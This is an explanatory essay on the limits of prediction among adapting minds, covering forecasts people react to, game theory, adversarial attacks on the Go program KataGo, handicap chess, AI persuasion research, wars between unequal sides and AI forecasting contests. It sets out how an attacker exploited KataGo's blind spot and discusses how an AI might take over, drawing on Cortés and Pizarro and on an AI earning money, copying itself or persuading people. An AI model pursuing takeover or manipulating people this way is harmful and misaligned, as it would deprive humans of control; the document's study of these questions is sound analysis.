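People who learn from an AI system's mistakes change the situation it faces. A rival who finds out what someone expects of them can do something else, whereas a weather forecast has no effect on the storm. Other minds can therefore cause surprises that better records of the past would not prevent.

### Forecasts that change what people do

A forecast that influences people can still come true. Suppose a candidate would get 60% of the vote if nobody published a forecast, but each point above 50 in a published forecast moves a quarter of a percentage point of the vote to the underdog. If a pollster publishes 60%, the candidate gets 57.5%. If the pollster allows for the effect and publishes 58%, the candidate gets

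60 − 0.25 × (58 − 50) = 58%.

The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in 1954 that a forecast that stays correct after people react to it exists whenever their reactions change smoothly with the published number. To find that forecast, a pollster still has to know how strongly voters react, which is hard to learn before anyone has published one.

*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI developers largely ignore such reactions. They usually train a system on fixed data and test it on fixed problems, as if nobody would behave differently once the system was in use. In the extreme case, this could produce a system that predicts everything except how others respond to its arrival.

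The group gives three reasons why such a system couldn't learn to predict the responses too. First, there are no records of how people behave around such a system, because none has ever existed. Second, people may change their behaviour if they know a system is predicting it. Third, even twenty rivals with ten possible responses each could respond in 10<sup>20</sup> ways, which is too many to work through.

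Exploiting a pattern can also destroy it. Suppose an AI buyer for a supermarket discovers that farmers sell apples for 10p a kilo less on Friday afternoons. For every tonne it buys each week, the farmers charge another penny a kilo. If it buys *q* tonnes, it would expect from its old records to save £100 × *q*, but it actually saves £10 × *q* × (10 − *q*).

| Tonnes bought each week | Saving according to old records | Actual saving |
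|---|---|---|
| 2 | £200 | £160 |
| 5 | £500 | £250 |
| 9 | £900 | £90 |

Going from five tonnes to nine looks better on the old data but is worse in practice. Trivedi and colleagues call this *self-undermining*. They prove that it happens when other people's responses hurt the system enough to outweigh its direct gains, but the proof can't show how often responses do that much harm. A buyer that checked its bills would soon go back to five tonnes, so feedback can correct this kind of surprise.

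The group points out that developers can update an AI system within days, while organisations take months to change and laws take years. They see this mismatch as a danger to society. In a contest, the mismatch would also help the AI system, which could adjust to each of its opponents' responses before they had finished adjusting to it.

Their main concern is a failure in which nobody wins. They imagine AI agents that book restaurant tables their users may not need, and restaurants that overbook to compensate. Hundreds of people can't get dinner while tables stand empty, even though every system has worked as intended.

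### Rational players who can't learn to predict each other

Some opponents want the forecast to be wrong. In matching pennies, Anna and Ben each secretly turn a coin to heads or tails. Anna wins if the coins match, and Ben wins if they differ. If Ben could predict that Anna would choose heads, he would choose tails, but if Anna could predict that, she would choose tails too. If both make definite choices, they can't both predict correctly.

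In *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001), the game theorists Dean Foster and Peyton Young asked whether perfectly rational players could learn to predict each other by playing such a game repeatedly. They assumed, realistically, that neither player knows exactly how much the other values each outcome. For example, Anna might enjoy winning with heads slightly more than with tails.

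If both players tossed their coins, each could correctly predict a 50% chance of heads. But a rational player is willing to leave the choice to chance only if both sides of the coin look exactly equally good. Because Anna has a slight preference, the sides almost never look equally good to her, so she definitely chooses one. Foster and Young proved that, whatever method of learning the players use, in almost every round at least one of them gives a real chance to a choice the opponent is certain not to make.

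More computing power wouldn't help the players, and they aren't missing any possibilities, since there are only two. But the result requires perfect rationality. Foster and Young later showed that nearly rational players who test theories about each other as they go can come close to predicting each other most of the time.

### Playing safe without a prediction

Anna doesn't need to predict Ben to avoid losing to him. If she tosses her coin, she wins half the rounds on average whatever he does. Tossing the coin is a *minimax strategy*, which secures the best result a player can guarantee against any opponent. In 1928 von Neumann proved that such a strategy exists in any two-player *zero-sum* game with a finite list of moves. A game is zero-sum if one side's gain is always the other's loss.

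A penalty kick in football shows how to find one. Suppose the kicker's chances of scoring are as follows.

| | Keeper dives left | Keeper dives right |
|---|---|---|
| Kicker shoots left | 50% | 90% |
| Kicker shoots right | 90% | 70% |

If the kicker shoots left one time in three, at random, the chance of scoring is

(1/3 × 50%) + (2/3 × 90%) = 77% if the keeper dives left, and

(1/3 × 90%) + (2/3 × 70%) = 77% if the keeper dives right.

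A superintelligent keeper could know all this and still do no better if it couldn't tell where a particular kick was going. The guarantee applies to both sides, so neither a superintelligence nor a human opponent would always have to predict the other to hold its own.

Playing safe means giving up chances to exploit weak opponents. *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)*, an article on the chess site Lichess, begins with the example of rock-paper-scissors. Nobody can take advantage of a player who chooses at random, but that player wins no more often against a child who always picks rock than against anyone else. A safe strategy of this kind, called minimax, also exists for chess and Go, but nobody has been able to calculate it.

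The guarantee also depends on the rules, because it assumes that both players choose at the same moment. The robot hand in Tokyo beats even a random player at rock-paper-scissors because it detects the other hand's shape before forming its own. In a rich domain, nobody can list all of an opponent's possible moves, so nobody can calculate what is safe. A planner could prepare for the worst thing imaginable, but that is usually so bad that the resulting guarantee is worthless. Most real conflicts also aren't zero-sum. In a war, for example, both sides can lose.

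### A superhuman Go program and its blind spot

In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid, and they capture groups of their opponent's stones by surrounding them. KataGo, a Go program, plays far better than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained another program just to beat it (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022).

Most Go programs learn by playing against themselves. The attacking program instead played against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with weak early versions and moving on to stronger ones as it improved. It learned only from its own side of the games. To help it plan, it could check how KataGo's neural network would reply to any position.

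The attacker first learned to make KataGo pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games this way when KataGo played without looking ahead. Learning to do this took only 0.13% as much computation as training KataGo. The team then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the attacker lost the next 1,000 games.

After more training, the attacker learned a better strategy. The attacker leads KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. This works even when KataGo searches many moves ahead.

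| Positions KataGo examines per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the current one | 1,000 | 100% |
| About 4,000 | 1,000 | 97% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players when it searches about 4,000 positions per move. Searching ten million positions, about 2,400 times as many, takes more than an hour per move on a good home computer. The extra search helped, but KataGo still lost most of the games.

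KataGo typically put its chance of winning above 99% for most of a game it went on to lose, often until one move before it lost the ring of stones. It can represent every position on the board, including these, but it judged them very badly. It couldn't recover from losing so many stones.

The attacker is otherwise a poor player. Human amateurs beat it easily, it beats KataGo, and KataGo beats everybody else. Tessa, in Yudkowsky's story, relied on the observation that chess players can be ranked by overall strength, but in Go there is at least one exception to such a ranking.

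People can use the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team and a Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He also won after giving KataGo nine extra stones at the start. With that advantage, a human professional would almost never lose to anyone.

### Attempts to repair KataGo

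From December 2022, KataGo's developers started fewer than one in a thousand of its practice games from positions with rings. KataGo soon learned to beat the original attacker. But after Wang's team trained the attacker further, the attacker won 47% of its games against an improved KataGo that examined about 4,000 positions per move.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) retested this defence after KataGo had received much more training, and tested two other defences. One alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The other replaced KataGo's usual neural network with a vision transformer, in case the network's design caused the weakness.

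| Defence | New attacker's win rate at about 65,000 positions per move |
|---|---|
| Practice with rings, up to May 2024 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Different type of network | 78% |

The defences did make KataGo harder to beat. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research group FAR.AI, reports that one attacker won 65% of games against the December 2023 version when KataGo examined about 4,000 positions per move, and 27% when it examined about 65,000. Another attacker, trained from an early starting point against the nine-round version, won 81% of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move but only 4% when it examined about 4,000.

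Most of the successful attacks still used rings, with small changes to their size or contents. A person can explain to a beginner how to defend against all of them. KataGo had practised with a great many examples but hadn't learned the general idea. One attacker also found a new trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason and then can't legally take one back.

Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one attack that doesn't change takes little computation. In the nine-round experiment, training the attackers took 18 times as much computation as training the defenders. The researchers therefore think a program might become fully secure if it practised against a large enough collection of attacks. They also suggest using programs that keep learning while an opponent looks for weaknesses.

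These attacks relied on unusually good access to KataGo and a lot of computing power. The researchers had a copy of KataGo that never learned from its defeats, and training the main attacker would have taken about six years on a single powerful graphics chip. A rival government would need a copy of a superintelligence to attack it this way. The developers would have one, and could put it in the same situation thousands of times without it remembering the earlier attempts. A superintelligence wouldn't have such a copy of a human government to practise on.

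But exploiting a weakness doesn't always require such access. Pelrine needed only game records. The attacker also won 6% of its games against Leela Zero, another superhuman program, without having trained against it.

### Playing without a queen

A weaker player can also win by starting with an advantage. In The Intrinsic Perspective's *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario*, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel argues that small differences in starting position often matter more than intelligence. A casual player could beat a superintelligence at chess if the superintelligence had only a king and pawns. Hoel thinks a 30-second head start in the war game StarCraft would probably let great human players win consistently. He compares an AI system trying to conquer the world to a player who starts with one drone on a map covered with enemy bases.

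Handicap chess can test how large an advantage people need to beat a stronger opponent. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, titotal, rated about 1100, played Stockfish 14. On equal terms, titotal's estimated chance of winning was 1 in 1.3 million. When Stockfish started without a rook, titotal needed about 20 games to get a draw and another 30 to win.

Stockfish isn't designed to play with pieces missing, because it chooses moves as if its opponent will play as well as it does. Volunteers have trained versions of another engine, Leela Chess Zero, for these games. These versions keep the position complicated until their human opponents make mistakes. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who runs them on his home computers, has reported many of the results.

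| Leela starts without | Opponent | Speed | Leela's results |
|---|---|---|---|
| A knight | Aleksandr Lenderman, grandmaster | 15 minutes each, plus 10 seconds a move | 14 wins, 2 draws, 2 losses |
| A knight | Joel Benjamin, grandmaster | Slow | 1 win, 5 draws, 2 losses |
| A rook | Grandmasters in the world's top 50 | 3 minutes each, plus 2 seconds a move | 39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses |
| A rook | 17 players rated 1900–2463 | 90 minutes each, plus 30 seconds a move | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |
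| A queen, while the opponent lacks a knight | Jeffery Xiong, grandmaster | 3 minutes each, plus 1 second a move | Lost 14–20 |

Lenderman's games are in Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024), and Benjamin's are in a forum thread, *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*. Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* reports that Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best fast-chess players, lost 14–2 when Leela started without a knight and 9.5–4.5 when it started without a rook. Nakamura drew a match of even faster games in which Leela started without a queen.

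People do much better when they have time to think. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) estimates that Leela's rating when it plays without a rook is about 600 points lower in slow games than in fast ones. Kaufman thinks that in slow games, a player rated about 2400 would score 50% against Leela if it lacked a rook, and a player rated about 2600 would do so if it lacked a knight. If so, a player rated 2800 would score about 91% in slow games against Leela without a rook. But winning takes very accurate play. In Jerusalem, everyone who beat Leela when it lacked a rook had an accuracy of at least 97% by Lichess's measure, and some players lost with more than 90%.

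In Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), Kaufman describes offering $300 to the first strong player to win a series of fast games against the version of Leela that gives up its queen for a knight. Xiong won at a speed at which two grandmasters and nine international masters failed. He lost more games than he won on his first day, then learned how to play against it. Like KataGo, Leela was a fixed opponent that people could study.

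Results from ordinary online games are less reliable. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that these results overstate Leela's strength, because people who start winning move on to something harder, and many people copy Leela's fast pace and play worse than usual.

In fast chess games, skill can make up for a larger handicap than one earlier estimate suggested. Kaufman finds that in these games, people need to be nearly as strong as an international master just to break even with Leela when it plays without a queen. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* put AlphaZero's rating at about 3500 and assumed that losing a queen would lower that by about 2,000 points, so a grandmaster rated 2500 should "reliably crush" it. That prediction may still be right for slow games.

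Hoel's example of the king and pawns is sound, because some positions are lost however well anyone plays. It is less clear whether an AI system would start in such a position. Leela can't get another rook, but an AI system could earn money, make allies or copy itself. Starting with several hundred million copies, as in Karnofsky's scenario, would be very different from starting with one drone. A reader of Hoel's essay also thought people might hand over control because AI systems made better decisions.

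Hoel asks how an AI system could conquer the world if it can't even predict next week's weather. Another reader replies that the system wouldn't need a forecast if its plan worked in any weather.

### Whether people are too unpredictable to persuade

An AI system with few resources might try to get people to help it. Persuaders can succeed without predicting exactly what anyone will do, though this would be difficult if human behaviour were too chaotic to influence reliably. Researchers have now compared AI systems with people who persuade for a living.

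Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, set AI systems against champion debaters and professional canvassers. The AI systems were more persuasive than the debaters and nearly three times as effective as the canvassers at getting people to donate real money. An AI system could also hold thousands of conversations at once.

An earlier study by Hackenburg and colleagues, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), suggests how this is possible. Nearly 77,000 people discussed political issues with 19 AI models. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions up to 27%. Tailoring the arguments to each person mattered much less. Giving people a lot of information worked best, though the most persuasive models also tended to make more false claims.

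So an AI system can influence people on average without a detailed model of any one of them. This contradicts the claim that people are too unpredictable to influence, but it's weaker evidence that an AI system could influence a determined opponent, because the people in these studies had agreed to take part and had no particular reason to resist. A guard who expects manipulation can refuse to talk, and a government can warn its citizens after the first campaign.

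### Wars between unequal sides

In wars, both sides adapt and the rules aren't fixed. Ivan Arreguín-Toft's *How the Weak Win Wars* (2001) examined conflicts since 1800 in which one side had roughly ten times the power of the other, judged by population and armed forces. The stronger side won about 70% of them, but the weaker side's share of victories rose from about 12% in the first half of the nineteenth century to about 55% between 1950 and 1998.

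Arreguín-Toft thinks the result depends largely on how the two sides' strategies interact. When both sides fought the same way, such as army against army, the stronger side won about three-quarters of the time. When they fought in opposite ways, such as an army against guerrillas, the weaker side won more than 60% of the time. Guerrillas avoid the battles they would lose and prolong the war until the stronger side gives up.

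An AI system could resemble either side. At first it might have far fewer resources than humanity, and these wars show that the side with fewer resources can win. If it later became much more powerful, people might hope to wear it down as guerrillas do. But many of the stronger countries lost because they could withdraw without risking their survival, and an AI system might have no reason to withdraw. Arreguín-Toft's comparison also covers differences in armies and populations but not in intelligence, since the people on both sides were equally intelligent.

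*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), by the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, examines small forces that took over large regions. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers and captured the Aztec capital two years later. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro seized the Inca emperor with 168 men. Kokotajlo argues that they had only a modest advantage in technology and experience, and that an AI system might likewise take over without being vastly ahead of everyone else.

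Cortés didn't foresee everything. In 1520 the governor of Cuba sent a larger force under Pánfilo de Narváez to arrest him. Cortés captured Narváez and recruited most of his men. Soon afterwards the Aztecs drove the Spaniards out of the capital and killed hundreds of them. Cortés retreated to his allies in Tlaxcala, an old enemy of the Aztecs, and returned with tens of thousands of local soldiers.

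The conquerors also had help they hadn't planned. Smallpox reached the Aztec capital in 1520 and killed the new emperor, and the Incas had just fought a civil war. Local allies did much of the fighting in Mexico, so the 500 Spaniards didn't defeat the empire alone. Kokotajlo also chose cases in which the small force won. In 1528 Narváez led about 300 men into Florida, with much the same weapons and horses as Cortés, and only four survived.

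## How well people and AI systems forecast real events

Kokotajlo already knew how his conquerors' campaigns had turned out when he chose them as examples. Forecasting tournaments avoid this problem because the organisers write the questions before anyone knows the answers and then count every forecast. In *The Future Belongs To Four-Year-Olds*, Tetlock's co-author Gardner considers tournaments a more informative test of AI than most, because their questions concern messy human affairs rather than the closed world of a board game.

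### Scoring a forecast

Researchers usually grade such forecasts by the *Brier score*. For a yes-or-no question, they take the probability a forecaster gave, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it didn't, and square the result. Suppose someone gives an 80% chance that a government will fall this year and a 30% chance that dockers will strike. The government falls and the dockers keep working, so the two scores are

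(0.8 − 1)<sup>2</sup> = 0.04 and (0.3 − 0)<sup>2</sup> = 0.09,

and the average is 0.065. Lower is better. Perfect foresight scores 0, and answering 50% to everything scores 0.25.

Squaring the error makes honesty the best policy. If an event really has a 70% chance, a forecaster who says 70% can expect a score of

0.7 × 0.3<sup>2</sup> + 0.3 × 0.7<sup>2</sup> = 0.21,

while one who says 100% can expect 0.30. But 0.21 is also the best that anyone can do on such questions without knowing more. A score of 0.21 could therefore come from a perfect forecaster with hard questions or a poor one with easy questions.

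For this reason, a score means little without a baseline. In a desert town where it rains on 2% of days, someone who forecasts a 2% chance of rain every morning scores about 0.02 without knowing anything about that day's weather. The baseline also depends on how far ahead the question looks. If finance ministers have a 3% chance of leaving office each month, a person who knows only that rate scores about 0.03 when asked whether a minister will still be in office in a month, and about 0.25 when asked about two years.

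### Experts, superforecasters and the years ahead

Tetlock began his research in the 1980s because eminent analysts disagreed so deeply about how the cold war was going (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). He collected forecasts that events could later prove right or wrong. His book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) covered 284 experts and roughly 28,000 forecasts. The average expert did little better than a dart-throwing chimpanzee, as Tetlock put it, and worse than simple rules that extended recent trends.

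The superforecasters of the Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock helped to lead from 2011, did much better. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, in which superforecasters' predictions 300 days ahead were as reliable as ordinary forecasters' predictions 60 days ahead. That gap is even larger than the one Sotala cites.

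Accurate forecasting doesn't seem to depend on knowing a subject well. In 2022 researchers brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI and pandemics. The two groups performed about equally well on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

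Accuracy falls as forecasts reach further ahead. Tetlock and Gardner report in *Superforecasting* (2015) that the accuracy of experts in Tetlock's first study fell toward chance for forecasts about five years ahead. How quickly it falls depends on the subject. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) revisited forecasts from 1988 and 1997, some of which looked 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at judging which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at judging which borders would move.

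Kokotajlo's own 2021 forecast, *What 2026 Looks Like*, shows a similar split. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) finds that its technical predictions mostly held up, including chatbots that write notes to themselves and then become agents, but that most of its political and cultural predictions did not. This is only one forecast, and people still discuss it partly because so much of it came true.

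### Language models catch up

An AI forecaster is usually a language model with software that makes it search the news, break a question into parts and estimate a probability. In a live tournament in 2023, GPT-4 did not do significantly better than answering 50% to every question, according to *Foresight Arena* (2026). In 2025, leading models were overconfident on 300 questions from Kalshi, a market where people bet on events, and most did worse than predicting the base rate, according to a result cited in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026).

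The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench is the main comparison of AI models with superforecasters. Each round has 250 "market" questions, taken from betting and forecasting sites, and 250 "dataset" questions, which software generates from records such as share prices and counts of armed conflicts. Dataset questions require forecasts for up to eight dates, from a week to ten years ahead. In early results, superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.096, the public 0.121 and the best model 0.122 (lower is better).

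The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* quotes two guesses from 2025 about when AI would match top forecasters. The statistician Nate Silver expected it to take 10 to 15 years, and the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two. Cowen's guess looks closer. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) soon claimed that its system matched top forecasters on ForecastBench, though it also called that benchmark relatively easy.

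In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, that it could no longer statistically distinguish several AI systems from superforecasters. The best of these systems came from Cassi AI. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, there would be a 41% chance of a gap at least as large as the one observed. The comparison therefore didn't detect a difference in accuracy, which is weaker than showing that none exists.

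By September, Harford was reporting scores of 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best AI system and 62.8 for the public. These scores use a newer scale, on which always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100.

### Two-year-old forecasts and borrowed prices

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, immediately complained in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts in the comparison dated from July 2024. It also objected that they came from individuals working largely alone, although superforecasters normally argue in teams and keep updating their forecasts. The institute had acknowledged the age of the data and promised a new round for autumn 2026.

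The human sample is also small. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) counts 39 superforecasters who forecast once, and only 57 of their market questions had resolved by August. The AI systems answered entirely different questions, so the comparison relies on an adjustment for question difficulty.

The forecasters also saw a recent market price for each market question. A price sums up what many bettors think, so a model can do well by repeating it. Dominus calculated that copying the price would have scored about 71 on the 100-point scale. The benchmark's own basic models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, so even with the price they did worse than if they had copied it.

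Dominus tested 527 entries and, after allowing for the number of tests, found that 442 did demonstrably worse than the market price and none did demonstrably better. The two that came closest to beating it were the superforecasters, by 0.017 Brier points, and Cassi's system, by 0.022. The best AI system and the superforecasters may each add some information beyond the market price, but the evidence for both is thin.

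Good Judgment's counterexample is even weaker. It says that its forecasters beat both the market and an AI system on the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions, for instance by giving a 100% chance to a cut in September 2025 when the market gave a chance in the low 90s. But when the cut came, a 100% forecast improved on a 92% forecast by only 0.08<sup>2</sup> = 0.0064 in squared error, and it would have received the worst possible score of 1 if the cut hadn't come. A few decisions are not enough to judge whether such confidence is justified.

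### The Metaculus contests

Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs fresher comparisons. When Metaculus (2026) launched its latest series in February, people were ahead, and it projected that AI would overtake its "Pros", a group of proven forecasters, by mid-2027. (They are a different group from Good Judgment's superforecasters, as Good Judgment's *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* is careful to point out.)

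That spring, ten Pros and a team of the best bots answered the same 99 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. All resolved within about five months. The Pros won by 1.25 points, with a margin of error from a 4.87-point win to a 2.37-point loss. They had won by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. On yes-or-no questions, a 20-point lead means the Pros gave roughly 22% higher probability to what happened, and a 1.25-point lead means about 1% higher.

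The Pros did better than the bots on 64% of the questions, and nine of the ten Pros individually beat every bot. The Pros did better on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, but the bots did better on the 21 questions that asked for a number. Metaculus warns against reading much into such small groups of questions.

An AI system won the Metaculus Cup for the first time in the summer 2026 contest, which ended on 5 September. Hundreds of people and bots took part, and AI systems also came second and fifth. The best AI system in the spring Cup had come third. Questions ranged from the price of oil to whether a hantavirus outbreak would spread beyond the passengers of a cruise ship. The winning system's developer, Jeffrey Liang, says he spent less than 150 hours on it.

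| Contest | Questions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, second quarter of 2025 | 93 | Pros ahead by 20 points |
| Metaculus, spring 2026 | 99 | Pros ahead by 1.25 points, within the margin of error |
| ForecastBench market questions, August 2026 | 57 for the superforecasters, up to about 3,000 for AI systems | Cassi's system ahead by about 0.005 Brier points |
| Metaculus Cup, summer 2026 | About 50 | AI systems first, second and fifth |

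A forecaster's rank in the Cup is hard to interpret. Each Cup has only about fifty questions, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, so luck matters. The scoring also rewards persistence, because entrants score higher for being right sooner and for longer. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review by Metaculus, shows how much this can raise a bot's rank. In the spring Cup, one fairly simple bot ranked in the top 3% of more than a thousand people, but only 33rd when compared with the 54 who had answered most of the questions.

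Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with one of the competing start-ups, calls such placings exhibition results in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026). But he has changed his mind since 2025, when he thought language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that "AI will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams with simple tools. These contests can begin to test that prediction. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that chess is a misleading guide to other fields because people are unusually handicapped in it by their slow calculation. In many other fields, including forecasting, they think most of the remaining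 error comes from chance in the world itself, and people are already close to the limit.

The pair had reason to be suspicious because they had found serious errors in published models said to predict civil wars, according to the Carnegie Endowment's notes to an interview with Kapoor. Once they corrected the errors, the elaborate models did no better than old, simple ones.

The prediction has held so far. It allows for AI systems to match a team of professionals, and none of these contests tests geopolitics alone. But a system on its way far past human level would also spend some time near parity, and the bots closed most of a 20-point gap in about a year. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the bots' progress should now stall. It is unclear how far ahead the bots would have to get to refute the prediction, because Narayanan and Kapoor didn't define "meaningfully" and weren't sure how much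 to allow for small human faults such as misjudging how confident to be.

In AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*, Daniel Reeves guesses that AI may become slightly superhuman at forecasting but not much more, because most things we care about are about as hard to predict as next month's weather. His earlier study found that prediction markets were only slightly better than simple statistical models at predicting American football, baseball and box-office takings.

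Yet Reeves denies that this would make AI a normal technology. He thinks forecasting is the exception, and that AI will eventually far surpass people at most other things. If he is right, a limit on forecasting wouldn't protect people from a machine much better than them at engineering or programming.

Scott Alexander puts about 70% on the opposite view, that AI will forecast much better than the best people. In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, he points out that leagues deliberately make sport unpredictable by capping salaries and sharing out new players to keep teams evenly matched. In Reeves's sports data, markets beat a constant forecast of 50% by about 0.04 Brier points. On Metaculus questions, the Pros beat a comparable baseline by 0.13, so there is evidently more room for skill in forecasting world events than in forecasting football.

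Alexander estimates that forecasts have modest room to improve, though he admits his arithmetic is rough. If a market gives a 50% chance to an event that will happen, he estimates that the best possible AI would on average give it 54%, 56% or 62%, depending on which of three earlier advances he uses as an analogy. One of these is the progress of chess engines since 1997.

Even a few points could matter to someone who can bet repeatedly, because small edges accumulate, as they do over the moves of a chess game. One developer of an AI forecaster turned $35 into $1.94 million on Kalshi in seven months, almost sixteen doublings. That return was the sixth-best in the site's history, though, and the top of any such list will include some luck.

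### What thirteen thousand facts couldn't predict

The Fragile Families Challenge suggests where a limit on forecasting accuracy might come from. Matthew Salganik and colleagues described it in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020). The challenge used data from a study that had followed thousands of American children from birth. The organisers gave 160 teams almost 13,000 variables on 4,242 families, covering birth to age nine, along with six outcomes at age 15 for half of the families. The teams had to predict the same outcomes for the other half, including the child's school grades, whether the family would be evicted and whether a parent would lose a job.

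The best entries explained about a fifth of the variation in grades and in material hardship, and about a twentieth in the other four outcomes. A simple model did almost as well using only the mother's race, education and marital status, and the same or a similar outcome measured at age nine.

Better methods might not have helped much. The teams used very different ones, but they made similar predictions and were badly wrong about the same families. Ian Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families to find out why, and published the results four years later in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*. They distinguish two kinds of error. One would remain even with perfect use of the recorded facts, because some events happen after the last survey and the surveys miss some circumstances. The other arises because there are too few examples to learn from. In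 the challenge, the number of facts recorded about each family was about six times the number of families whose outcomes the teams could see.

This ceiling comes partly from missing data and partly from events that can't be predicted years ahead. If a neighbour helps a child with homework and no survey asks about neighbours, a superintelligence with the same data would miss this too, but it could find out by asking. It couldn't find out when the child was nine that a drunk driver would injure the child's father four years later. The challenge can't show how much of the unexplained variation comes from each source.

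Tournament forecasters can look for missing facts, and AI systems have an obvious advantage at this. De Neufville describes a bot that read Amharic election results in Ethiopian government PDFs and monitored Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans. People could do the same, but few would for one question. Some events that look like chance to a human forecaster may be predictable from facts that are tedious to find.

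Start-ups can also remove a bot's knowledge of recent events and test whether a different method would have done better on an old question. This gives forecasting a little of the exact replay that makes chess well studied, although the test can't show how events would have changed if the bot had acted differently.

### Longer horizons and untested questions

Barak and Edelman's curve implies that AI's advantage should shrink as the horizon lengthens. These contests can't yet confirm this, because the Cup covers only four months and Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* noted in spring 2026 that the resolved questions were mostly the shortest-range ones. A forecaster at the start-up Mantic thinks humans still forecast better over periods of years, but competent AI forecasters haven't existed for long enough to check.

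AI systems currently have hardly any advantage over the best human forecasters, so it would be hard to tell whether that advantage shrinks over longer time horizons. Researchers could instead track the gap between AI systems and the public, which is already clear, as longer-term questions resolve. They would have to account for everyone's scores becoming more similar as the best-justified forecast approaches 50%.

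A mind that wants to steer events also needs to forecast what will happen if it takes a particular action. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, the systems did much worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The institute is now working with Freeciv, a computer game about building civilisations, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what follows. They can't replay real history this way, so success in Freeciv might not carry over to real events.

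Forecasters of both kinds have also repeatedly underestimated AI progress. In summer 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, famous open questions in mathematics, within the year, and Alexander counts this among their failures. Events that a forecaster gives a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty, and a single wrong assumption could explain many of these misses. But the usual method of starting from past rates and adjusting slightly will probably fail when those rates are changing.

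### Events nobody asked about

All these contests score answers to questions that somebody thought to ask. If the question writers overlook the same possibility as the forecasters, no question will cover it. Prospect reports that Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to remain bad at predicting rare, surprising events such as revolutions, but a tournament could test this only for revolutions named in its questions.

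Surprises can still affect the answers to ordinary questions. About 95% fewer people passed through American airport security in April 2020 than a year earlier. Anyone who had forecast April's passenger numbers in the autumn of 2019 would have been badly wrong because of the pandemic, even if the question never mentioned disease. So forecasters' errors on a broad set of questions about prices, travel and deaths can show that their models were missing something.

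The Brier score is a poor measure of the harm done by a missed event. If a forecaster gives 1% to an event and it happens, the score for that question is 0.98, whether the event is an epidemic or a film award. Over 200 questions, this adds about 0.005 to the average, roughly the gap between Cassi's system and the superforecasters on market questions.

We could learn more from forecasts of numbers. Suppose a forecaster gives ranges that should contain the result 98% of the time. Out of 200 results, about four should fall outside. If twenty do, either the forecaster's model leaves out important causes or its odds are wrong, but we can't tell which from the count alone. Because AI systems can write out their reasoning, judges could check after each miss whether the system had mentioned the cause.

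Alexander expects that a much better forecaster would also be better at noticing dangers that nobody has written a question about, such as a new coronavirus before 2020. This may be true, since both tasks require knowing a great deal about how things go wrong. But a bot trained on old tournament questions is not rewarded for raising a danger that the question writers missed.
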